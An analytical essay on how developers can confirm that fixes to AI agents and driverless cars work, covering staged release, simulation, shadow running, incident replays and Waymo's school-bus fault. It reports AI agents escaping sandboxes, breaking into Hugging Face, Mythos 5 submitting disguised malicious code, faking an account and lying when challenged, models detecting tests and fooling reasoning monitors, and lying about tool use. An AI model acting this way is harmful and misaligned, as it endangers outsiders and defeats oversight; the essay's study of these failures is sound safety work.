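Small stages limit the harm only if each failure comes to light before the next stage begins. A drug trial in London in March 2006 did not meet this condition. It was the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began ten minutes apart. Five of the six men on the drug developed severe headaches, a median of 60 minutes after their infusion and none sooner than 50 minutes. By then, staff had given the drug to nearly everyone due to receive it. All six became critically ill within 16 hours, but all survived.

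The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) concluded that the TGN1412 trial did not need to treat six people at once to assess safety. It recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge in one before the next is dosed, and asked trial planners to justify its length. An interval of two hours would probably have meant that TGN1412 injured one man instead of six. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an expert group set up by the British government went further for higher-risk drugs and wanted only one person to receive the first dose.

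A company can wait between the stages of a release, even though it cannot leave two hours between individual uses of a chatbot. How long it should wait depends on how long the failure takes to show. People may notice missing files the same day, but a security hole that a coding assistant leaves in a program could go unnoticed for months. A release that reaches everyone in a week offers little protection against the security hole, however small its first stage is. The statisticians also wanted trial plans to state how long laboratory results would take, because a result that arrives after the next dose is too late to prevent it. The equivalent for an AI developer is to finish reviewing the logs from one stage before starting the next.

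### How much confidence clean use can give

Staged release reduces the harm done before a failed fix is discovered, but it does not reduce the number of failure-free uses needed to confirm a good one. For very rare failures, that number can be too large to achieve in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined software for aircraft, trains and similar systems, some of which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees the software run for *t* hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. On this basis, they would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to give the software an even chance of running a billion more.

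By the same reasoning, after 300,000 clean uses there is a 50% chance that the next 300,000 will also be clean, but only a 23% chance that the next million will be.

A developer may already believe that a fix works, based on its tests, its understanding of the change and its record with earlier fixes. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but find that it usually adds little. Someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that software will typically run for a million hours without failing must, in effect, have believed it beforehand. A good record is also limited evidence. If all *n* earlier attempts succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes that the new attempt is just like the old ones.

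Every change to a system also weakens the evidence gathered before it. Most statistical models of software reliability assume that fixes work, but a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence that this hasn't happened except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure. Strictly speaking, the count of uses without a failure therefore returns to zero with every change, including each adjustment OpenAI made to its safeguards after restoring access to its long-running model.

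Later fixes also tend to help less, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

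*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, found similar limits for self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, had passed 220 million by March 2026 (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*).

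Small improvements take still longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and 215 billion to show that they are 5% safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By their formula, it would take about 412,000 uses of the coding assistant to show that a fix had cut failures from 30 to 24 per 100,000 uses. About 99 of those uses would fail even if the fix worked as well as the developer hoped.

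AI developers can accumulate exposure much faster than car makers. A million relevant uses an hour comes to a billion in six weeks. That much use can confirm very low failure rates for ordinary tasks, provided the detection rate is high. Developers can also learn sooner by counting a more common and less serious event. Showing that self-driving cars crash no more often than human drivers takes only 1.6 million miles without a crash, and an AI company could similarly count the attempts that its safeguards block. This shortcut can mislead, because a fix may reduce the common event more than the rare one.

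### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

Many developers will want to know whether a fix lowered the failure rate, rather than what the absolute rate is. The obvious method is to compare failures before and after the fix, but several things can make that comparison misleading.

One problem with user reports is that they lack a denominator. If users reported 40 deleted files in the month before a fix and 20 in the month after, the failure rate has halved only if the number of relevant requests and the share of failures that people report both stayed the same. For medicines, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. The total number of conversations is not a good denominator either. If only 10,000 of a million clean conversations gave the assistant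 a chance to delete anything, they rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000 for conversations where deletion was possible. Companies also tend to act just after a burst of reports, when the number would often have fallen back even if they had done nothing.

Other things also change at the same time as a fix, which makes its effect harder to isolate. The Royal Statistical Society warned that when a trial treats groups of volunteers on different dates, any change in staff, procedures or even the weather can look like an effect of the drug. AI developers often make this worse by releasing several changes together, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The standard for comparison can also shift. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car with a lower death rate than drivers had in 1994 might still be worse than the drivers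 it replaced in 2013.

A *holdout group* solves much of this. The developer keeps a random set of users on the old version and compares the two groups over the same period, so that outside changes affect both. To separate the effect of retraining from that of a new monitor, the developer needs a third group that gets only one of the two. Meanwhile, the holdout users continue to suffer the original failure. If the fix almost eliminates that failure, about 25,000 uses in each group are enough, and seven or eight failures occur in the holdout group. If the fix removes only a fifth of the failures, each group needs about 930,000 uses, and about 500 failures occur across the two groups.

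Misbehavior rates can also mislead when the new version is more capable. Greenblatt observes that models misbehave most on tasks that are very hard for them, and that these tasks change as the models improve. Repeating the same set of tasks can therefore make a new model look better behaved because the tasks have become easy for it. Results from real use can make it look worse behaved, because users may give it harder tasks. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of hard tasks and never on easy ones, and 5% of its tasks are hard. It then cheats on 0.5% of tasks overall. A new version cheats on only 5% of equally hard tasks, but users trust it with more of them, so they now make up 20% of the total. The overall rate doubles to 1%, even though the new version cheats half as often on hard tasks.

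Greenblatt's experience shows how hard it is to untangle such changes. Opus 4.6 cheated much more brazenly than Opus 4.5, but around the time it came out he had begun giving models work that seems to encourage cheating. Opus 4.6 also left tasks badly unfinished less often. He attributes this mostly to its ability to keep about five times as much text in view, since both models tended to stop early only after a great deal of work. Someone who counted unfinished tasks might have concluded that Anthropic had largely fixed the problem, when the new model was mostly just doing more work before the problem appeared.

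Randomly assigning individual requests to the old or the new version would give both the same mix of tasks, so the comparison would be fair for the work people are doing now. It would not show how the new version behaves on the harder work people will give it once they trust it. To learn that, the developer has to keep counting failures after the full release and record how hard each task was for the model that attempted it.

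## What can be learned without exposing anyone

Testing an unproven fix in hundreds of thousands of real uses puts people at risk, so a developer should first find out which of its questions it can answer some other way. Under the *necessity condition*, a developer may expose people to such a fix only to get evidence that it cannot get from a less harmful source. Otherwise, the risk is needless. A release that meets the condition may still be wrong, because the possible harm may be too great.

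The condition applies to each question separately. The developer of the coding assistant can probably use old conversations to find out whether the retrained model still tries to delete files without asking, but they won't show whether users will give the assistant riskier work once they trust it. If the developer releases the model without checking the old conversations, some users may lose files to a fault the developer could have found on its own computers.

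Waiting also does harm, because users stay on the old, faulty version while the developer gathers other evidence. At a million relevant uses an hour and 30 failures per 100,000 uses, a week of extra checks would mean about 50,000 more deletions. The developer can avoid most of them by holding every deletion until the user confirms it. Where no such stopgap exists, gathering evidence slowly by other means may do more harm than a small, early release.

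### Simulating a deployment

The closest substitute for real use is probably the method that OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
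2. The new model writes the next reply, which no user ever sees.
3. An automated reviewer searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another AI model, working from fixed instructions, counts how often each known misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers count the same misbehaviours in real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

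The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. It finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how the model had behaved in deployment, although it had improved the method after the model's release. It made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

One method compared with the simulation was OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in seven (54%), a difference of only five cases. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it showed no difference between models and so gave no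 prediction.

The other baseline was to assume that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation scored better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, so it had no overall advantage. It did better when rates changed a lot, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. But a fix is supposed to change one, and assuming that the rate has stayed the same means assuming that the fix failed. The simulation's advantage on large changes is therefore more relevant to fixes than its overall result.

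Four of the forecasts show how widely the accuracy varied. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
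| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses a web browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The team's forecast for this behaviour was its least accurate, with a real rate 21 times the predicted one. If OpenAI had been trying to fix the behaviour, the forecast would have suggested that it had nearly disappeared, when it had more than tripled. The forecast for made-up facts would have misled a developer in the same way.

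The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. It did this by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations that real users had already had with GPT-5.4, which ruled out changes in what users asked as a source of error. Without the errors this comparison revealed, the largest miss would have been by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of these errors was that they had generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves the public. They have since corrected this.

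Before trusting a simulation's forecast about a fix, any developer can run the same check by simulating the version already in use. If the simulation does not reproduce the failure rate that users experience, there is little reason to believe its result for the new version.

The method deals well with evaluation awareness, at least in ordinary chat. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests. It is therefore harder to attribute a model's good behaviour in a simulated chat to its believing that it is being tested.

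Outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation without access to a company's private records. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. About 64% of the time, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. Guessing would be right half the time, so the public version might expose a badly exaggerated claim about a fix but could not settle a close dispute.

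### Rare failures, tools and long tasks

Simulation is least useful for rare failures, including some of those that matter most. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

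A developer can simulate more conversations, limited only by computing costs and the supply of suitable records. It can also sample more heavily from conversations where it expects the failure, then correct its estimates for the oversampling. If requests to delete something make up 1% of the coding assistant's traffic, sampling only those requests yields 100 times as many relevant cases for the same effort. The developer might collect 300,000 relevant uses this way without risking any files. But it has to know where to look, which it often will when the fix targets a familiar failure but won't when the fix has introduced a new one.

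Tool use is also hard to simulate. An agent working on a program may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other computers, and each result depends on the state of those files and computers at that moment. Developers can rarely reconstruct that state exactly. If they instead let the unreleased model act on live systems, the model may cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict.

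OpenAI's answer is to have another AI model imitate the tools. The company tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It gave the imitator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some network services. A third model then tried to tell the imitated work from the real work. It mistook the imitation for real work 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the third model could not tell the difference.

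The result is impressive, but it may not hold for the cases that matter to developers of fixes. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, and a successful fix often causes that. The judge was GPT-5.4, and the later GPT-6 Astra stated in most of UK AISI's simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. AISI built its simulation differently, but the comparison suggests that developers will have to keep improving their simulations as models get better at detecting them.

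Long tasks are hard for this method because it regenerates only one reply, and everything before that reply is the old model's work. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns, but it describes those experiments as preliminary. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a model's own recent activity can strongly affect what it does next. In September 2026, the company analysed incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It restarted Mythos 5 near the points where the model had done harm and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A simulation that ends after one reply could easily miss a failure that builds up over several turns.

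### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, a developer sends a copy of each live request to the new version while the old version continues to serve the user. The developer records the new version's answers and proposed actions without delivering the answers or carrying out the actions. For example, when a user asks the coding assistant to tidy a folder, the old version does the work and the developer logs the commands the new version proposes. If those commands include a deletion without permission, the developer can count the failure without anyone losing a file.

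This has several advantages over simulating old conversations. The requests are current, and the new version can run on the same software that serves the public, which should remove the kind of mismatch that OpenAI blames for its worst forecasts. The new version can also see the folder's current contents, so nothing has to be simulated for its first step. Because both versions receive identical requests, a change in the mix of tasks cannot distort the comparison.

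The main limitation of shadow running is that it shows the developer little beyond the first step. Once the new version proposes a change, the developer must either stop the run or simulate the consequences. By then the old version may have changed the real folder in some other way. Shadow running therefore works well for chatbots and for agents that fail through a single bad command. It would have revealed little about OpenAI's long-running model, which strung together steps that each looked acceptable.

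Users also can't respond to the new version during shadow running. For example, if the fix makes the assistant ask before it deletes anything, shadow running can show that it asks, but not whether users read the question or just click "yes", which may determine whether the fix saves any files.

During the shadow test, users still get the old version, as a holdout group would, and suffer its failures, about 90 of them over 300,000 relevant uses of the coding assistant. Those failures at least make the comparison informative, because a new version that proposes no unauthorised deletions on the same requests has almost certainly improved. The developer also has to make sure that the shadow version has no outside effects. Even a web search counts as one, because it sends words from a user's request to another company.

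### Replaying the Hugging Face break-in

A developer can also ask whether a fix would have stopped a failure that has already happened, as OpenAI did with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models ran code on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July.

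In October, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene before the models could reach outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

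The replay tested the monitors, not the models. The recorded agents could not react to anything, so evaluation awareness was not a problem. The result is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this particular sequence of events. But as in its replay of the long-running model's failures, OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to catch, and a monitor that flagged everything would also have passed. To rule that out, OpenAI would need to report how often the same monitors interrupt harmless work, which it could measure on recorded sessions without exposing anyone. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

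The replay also measured how long it took to raise an alert, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to halt a run. In the September sandbox escape, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for more than two hours. A similar delay in July would still have left more than a day to spare, if the agents had moved no faster than they did the first time.

That September escape is in one respect better evidence for the monitors than the replay, because OpenAI had not chosen it as a test. But it is only one success, and it doesn't show how many escapes went unnoticed. According to Diario TI, lightweight probes check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and a second AI model reviews whatever they flag. To look for what the probes miss, OpenAI also sends this reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag. Each failure found in that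 sample suggests about 20 that the probes missed, so the company could use it to estimate how often the probes miss failures, though the estimate would leave out any that the reviewer also misses.

Replays are more conclusive when a safeguard fails. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents and found that new ones designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that reasoning. One replay was enough to show this serious weakness without exposing outsiders to a second attack.

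### Replaying the UK institute's incident

Replaying an incident with a live model is harder, because the model may recognise the replay and can act differently. UK AISI tried this after its July 2026 incident. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute ran seven models 122 times on two imitation company networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

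In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook two outside software developers for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code, disguised as a bug fix, to a real project and created a second account to vouch for it. When another user of the site flagged the code as malicious, the model denied wrongdoing, replaced the code with a new version and claimed to have corrected a mistake. The developer refused the code. AISI's security monitoring detected the test system connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

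For the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack and let it continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access answered its commands. The model attacked in every run despite 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

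That last experiment in effect tested a simple fix, a written prohibition in the summary, and showed that it would not have been reliable. AISI notes that developers would usually put such an instruction in the original prompt, where it might work better. Anthropic's replay of its own incident also suggests that placement matters, because a reminder's effect wore off quickly.

The replay is less clear evidence of whether newer models have improved. Anthropic ran its own replay of the AISI incident, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In AISI's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked. After reading the transcripts, however, AISI's researchers think this may be partly because Opus 5.5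 more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

The same doubt applies to the newer Claude models' low attack rates in AISI's 100 invented scenarios. A model may also be able to work out more than its written suspicions show. Mythos 5 hardly ever suggested in those scenarios that it might be in an alignment test, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

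Another problem is that every model in the replay starts from Mythos 5's work. A newer model might never have targeted the developer, and the replay would then make it look worse than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that misbehaviour in its own replays may come partly from a model continuing what the transcript had begun.

A developer can avoid this by rebuilding the situation and letting each model start from the beginning. When Anthropic did this for the incident with the public software library, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's 100 scenarios, those two newer models delivered malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two organisations counted different actions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer that saw AISI's results without Anthropic's would probably think the problem was nearly solved.

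In Anthropic's version, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This is a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from that incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing around it is real. This seems right, and it makes replays better at showing that a fix has failed than that it has worked, because restraint is much weaker evidence than an attack if the model suspected a test.

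### What is left for real use

Replays can only test for failures that someone has already encountered. Anthropic admits that before its incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. It has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain. Deployment simulation covers more situations, but only those that arose with an earlier model. People find new uses for a more capable model, and earlier conversations don't include them. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes that OpenAI made during those deployments may explain some of this.

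Real use also involves people whose reactions nobody scripted. In AISI's incident, a stranger's warning led Mythos 5 to lie and try again. The designers of a simulation would have had to invent both the stranger and the warning. They would also have to invent the user who approves every deletion without reading the question, or the colleague who notices a security hole three months later.

Some of what seems to require real failures can be learned without them. A developer can plant harmless imitation failures in its own systems to see whether its monitors flag them and how long its staff take to stop them. These tests cannot show how often customers notice or report a real failure. The developer also cannot find out whether a forecast was accurate until people use the new version, which is why OpenAI's method ends with a check after release.

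Substitutes can make real use less dangerous even when they cannot replace it. With no prior evidence about the coding assistant's fix, the developer had to allow for 12 failures in a first stage of 40,000 uses. If the developer first sees no unauthorised deletions in 300,000 shadowed requests, it can plan for a rate below 1 in 100,000, and the same stage should produce fewer than 0.4 failures on average. This holds only for deletions the assistant would attempt in its first step. For deletions later in a long task, the developer still has to plan as if the fix had done nothing.

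## Who bears the harm, and whether they agreed

Once a developer has learned what it can from simulations and shadow tests, it can answer the remaining questions only through real use. The people this puts at risk differ widely in what they agreed to. Some are users who accepted the product's terms. Others use the product without knowing that a fix is unproven. The rest are *bystanders*, people the system can harm even though they neither use it nor agreed to its use.

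### What consent could mean

In a medical trial, consent means that people know the risk, are free to refuse it and can leave later. Accepting an AI system's terms of service is much weaker consent. The terms may include a warning that the system makes mistakes, but users usually accept them before anyone has discovered the fault or written the fix.

A developer can get much better consent than this fairly easily. The coding assistant's developer could invite users into an early-access group and tell them that the old version deleted files without permission in 30 of every 100,000 relevant requests, that the company thinks the new version does so less often but hasn't confirmed it, and that they should keep backups. People who join on those terms, and can return to the old version whenever they like, have given fairly full consent. But volunteers are probably more careful than other users,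 so their experience is an imperfect guide to everyone else's.

Most users receive changes automatically and cannot weigh a risk that nobody has told them about. Someone who reads that the company has "fixed" the deletion problem may stop making backups, and then an overconfident notice does more harm than no notice. A notice that the company has changed the assistant and is still checking the result would be honest, and it would not spoil a randomised comparison. Patients in blinded trials also agree to take part without knowing which treatment they will get.

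Consent is hard to establish for bystanders. The two software developers whom Mythos 5 mistook for part of a test had accepted no terms and received no notice. But requiring every bystander to agree would be far too strict, because it would forbid ordinary driving. People generally put up with risks from strangers when the risks are small and roughly mutual, and when everyone has to follow the same rules. If bystanders can consent at all, they do so mostly through those rules and through bodies that represent them, one of which refused consent in Austin, Texas.

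### Waymo and the Austin school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has spent more than a year trying to stop its cars from passing school buses while children get on and off. Few attempts to fix an automated system in live use have such a detailed public record, though a driverless taxi is very different from a coding assistant.

The fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Most of the fleet seems to have had this software by mid-September.

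On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report about the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's engineers found the cause that October, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.

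On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin Independent School District in a letter that software updates were in place. The district's buses all carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the local news outlet Community Impact reports that the district recorded five more violations after the letter. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still crossing the road, just after the student had moved out of the car's path.

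According to Waymo's recall report, the company began installing the fix on 5 November and did not reach the last car until 17 November, so some or all of the five violations may have involved cars still running the old software. The violations are therefore weaker evidence that the fix failed. But the dates also make Waymo's assurance to the district look worse, because the company said the updates were in place when it had only begun to install them.

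By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, and that day it asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo did not stop. The district recorded a 20th violation on 1 December and repeated its request on 4 December. A district spokesperson told Community Impact that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations".

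Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles the next day and filed it on 10 December. Here "recall" is a legal term for a correction Waymo had already made, so the filing changed nothing on the road. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo said it believed the November changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service.

The district also tried to help by lending Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour session in early December, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24. On 14 January the district again asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school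 travel hours.

The violation on 12 January was different. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past in another lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

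The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is premature, since the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But if the preliminary account is right, the fix may have worked: the car stopped, then moved again because a person gave it a wrong answer. An engineer could reasonably treat that as a separate fault, but it puts a child at the bus stop in the same danger, and the district would naturally have understood Waymo's assurance as a promise about both.

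It is still unclear whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

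### What the counts leave out

Waymo's general safety record is good. The company told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. It also says its cars have hit nobody while passing a school bus and, since the November update, have behaved better around buses than human drivers do.

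Crash rates cannot establish that last claim, because a car can be safer than people in general and still be worse at stopping for buses. Establishing it would require comparing how often Waymo cars and human drivers drive on when they encounter a stopped bus. The public knows roughly how many violations there were in Austin, but not how many encounters. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer puts the number of encounters at "thousands" a week across the United States. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the exact figure for every vehicle. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency's November filing marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

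Most comparisons can go either way without knowing how often vehicles encountered stopped school buses. The district has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, of which Waymo's 24 are about 0.3%. Assuming the two counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers if they accounted for less than 0.3% of those encounters, and better if they accounted for more. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, prefers to compare Waymo with the people who received a violation in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second. That is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver. But he has a point, because all the cars run much the same software, so one correction ought to reach them all.

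The figures from before and after the fix are no clearer. The district averaged 1.5 violations a week before the fix and had five in total over the eight weeks after it, which ended on 12 January. Schools were probably closed for holidays for about three of those weeks, and at the old rate, five school weeks would produce five violations or fewer about a quarter of the time. The drop would be fairly strong evidence of improvement if schools had been open for all eight weeks.

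NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix is compatible with a large drop in the incident rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the incidents had split evenly between those two periods, the monthly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. Waymo's run without citations since March is weak evidence of improvement, because it includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on someone recording the violation, which is much less likely where buses have no cameras.

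The fix most likely removed one cause and left others. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and any before late August must have had another cause.

### Whether Waymo should have stopped

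Waymo had a serious argument for refusing to suspend service. The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours of every school day, and many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. If human drivers injure pedestrians 12 times as often as Waymo's cars do, the suspension might have put more children in danger than it protected. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The Waymo had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and she had minor injuries. Waymo's own model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

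But the argument depends on numbers that Waymo had and the district did not. Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* that researchers have a duty to design and analyse field experiments seriously, because these experiments directly affect the people in them, and society should learn as much as possible from what those people contribute. They are writing about academic projects, but the duty seems at least as strong for a company whose evidence comes from children who never volunteered. If a company wants to overrule a school district based on its own data, it should share that data with the district.

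Waymo also had options between stopping altogether and carrying on. In spring 2026, it restricted its service quickly over other faults. After one of its empty cars drove into floodwater on 20 April, the company excluded places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads that same day, before it had a final fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). After seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began to resume it on 25 June, once it had started installing new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo could evidently change where and when its cars drove at short notice, so it might have kept them away from scheduled school bus stops at the times when children use them. In a city with 519 school buses, this could have removed a lot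 of service, but less than the district asked for.

These cases differ in who was in danger. Floodwater and construction zones endanger passengers as well as people outside the car, while a car that passes a school bus endangers almost only the children. No public evidence shows that this difference influenced Waymo's decisions, but frightened passengers can switch to another taxi service, which gives the company a commercial incentive to protect them that doesn't apply to children at a bus stop.

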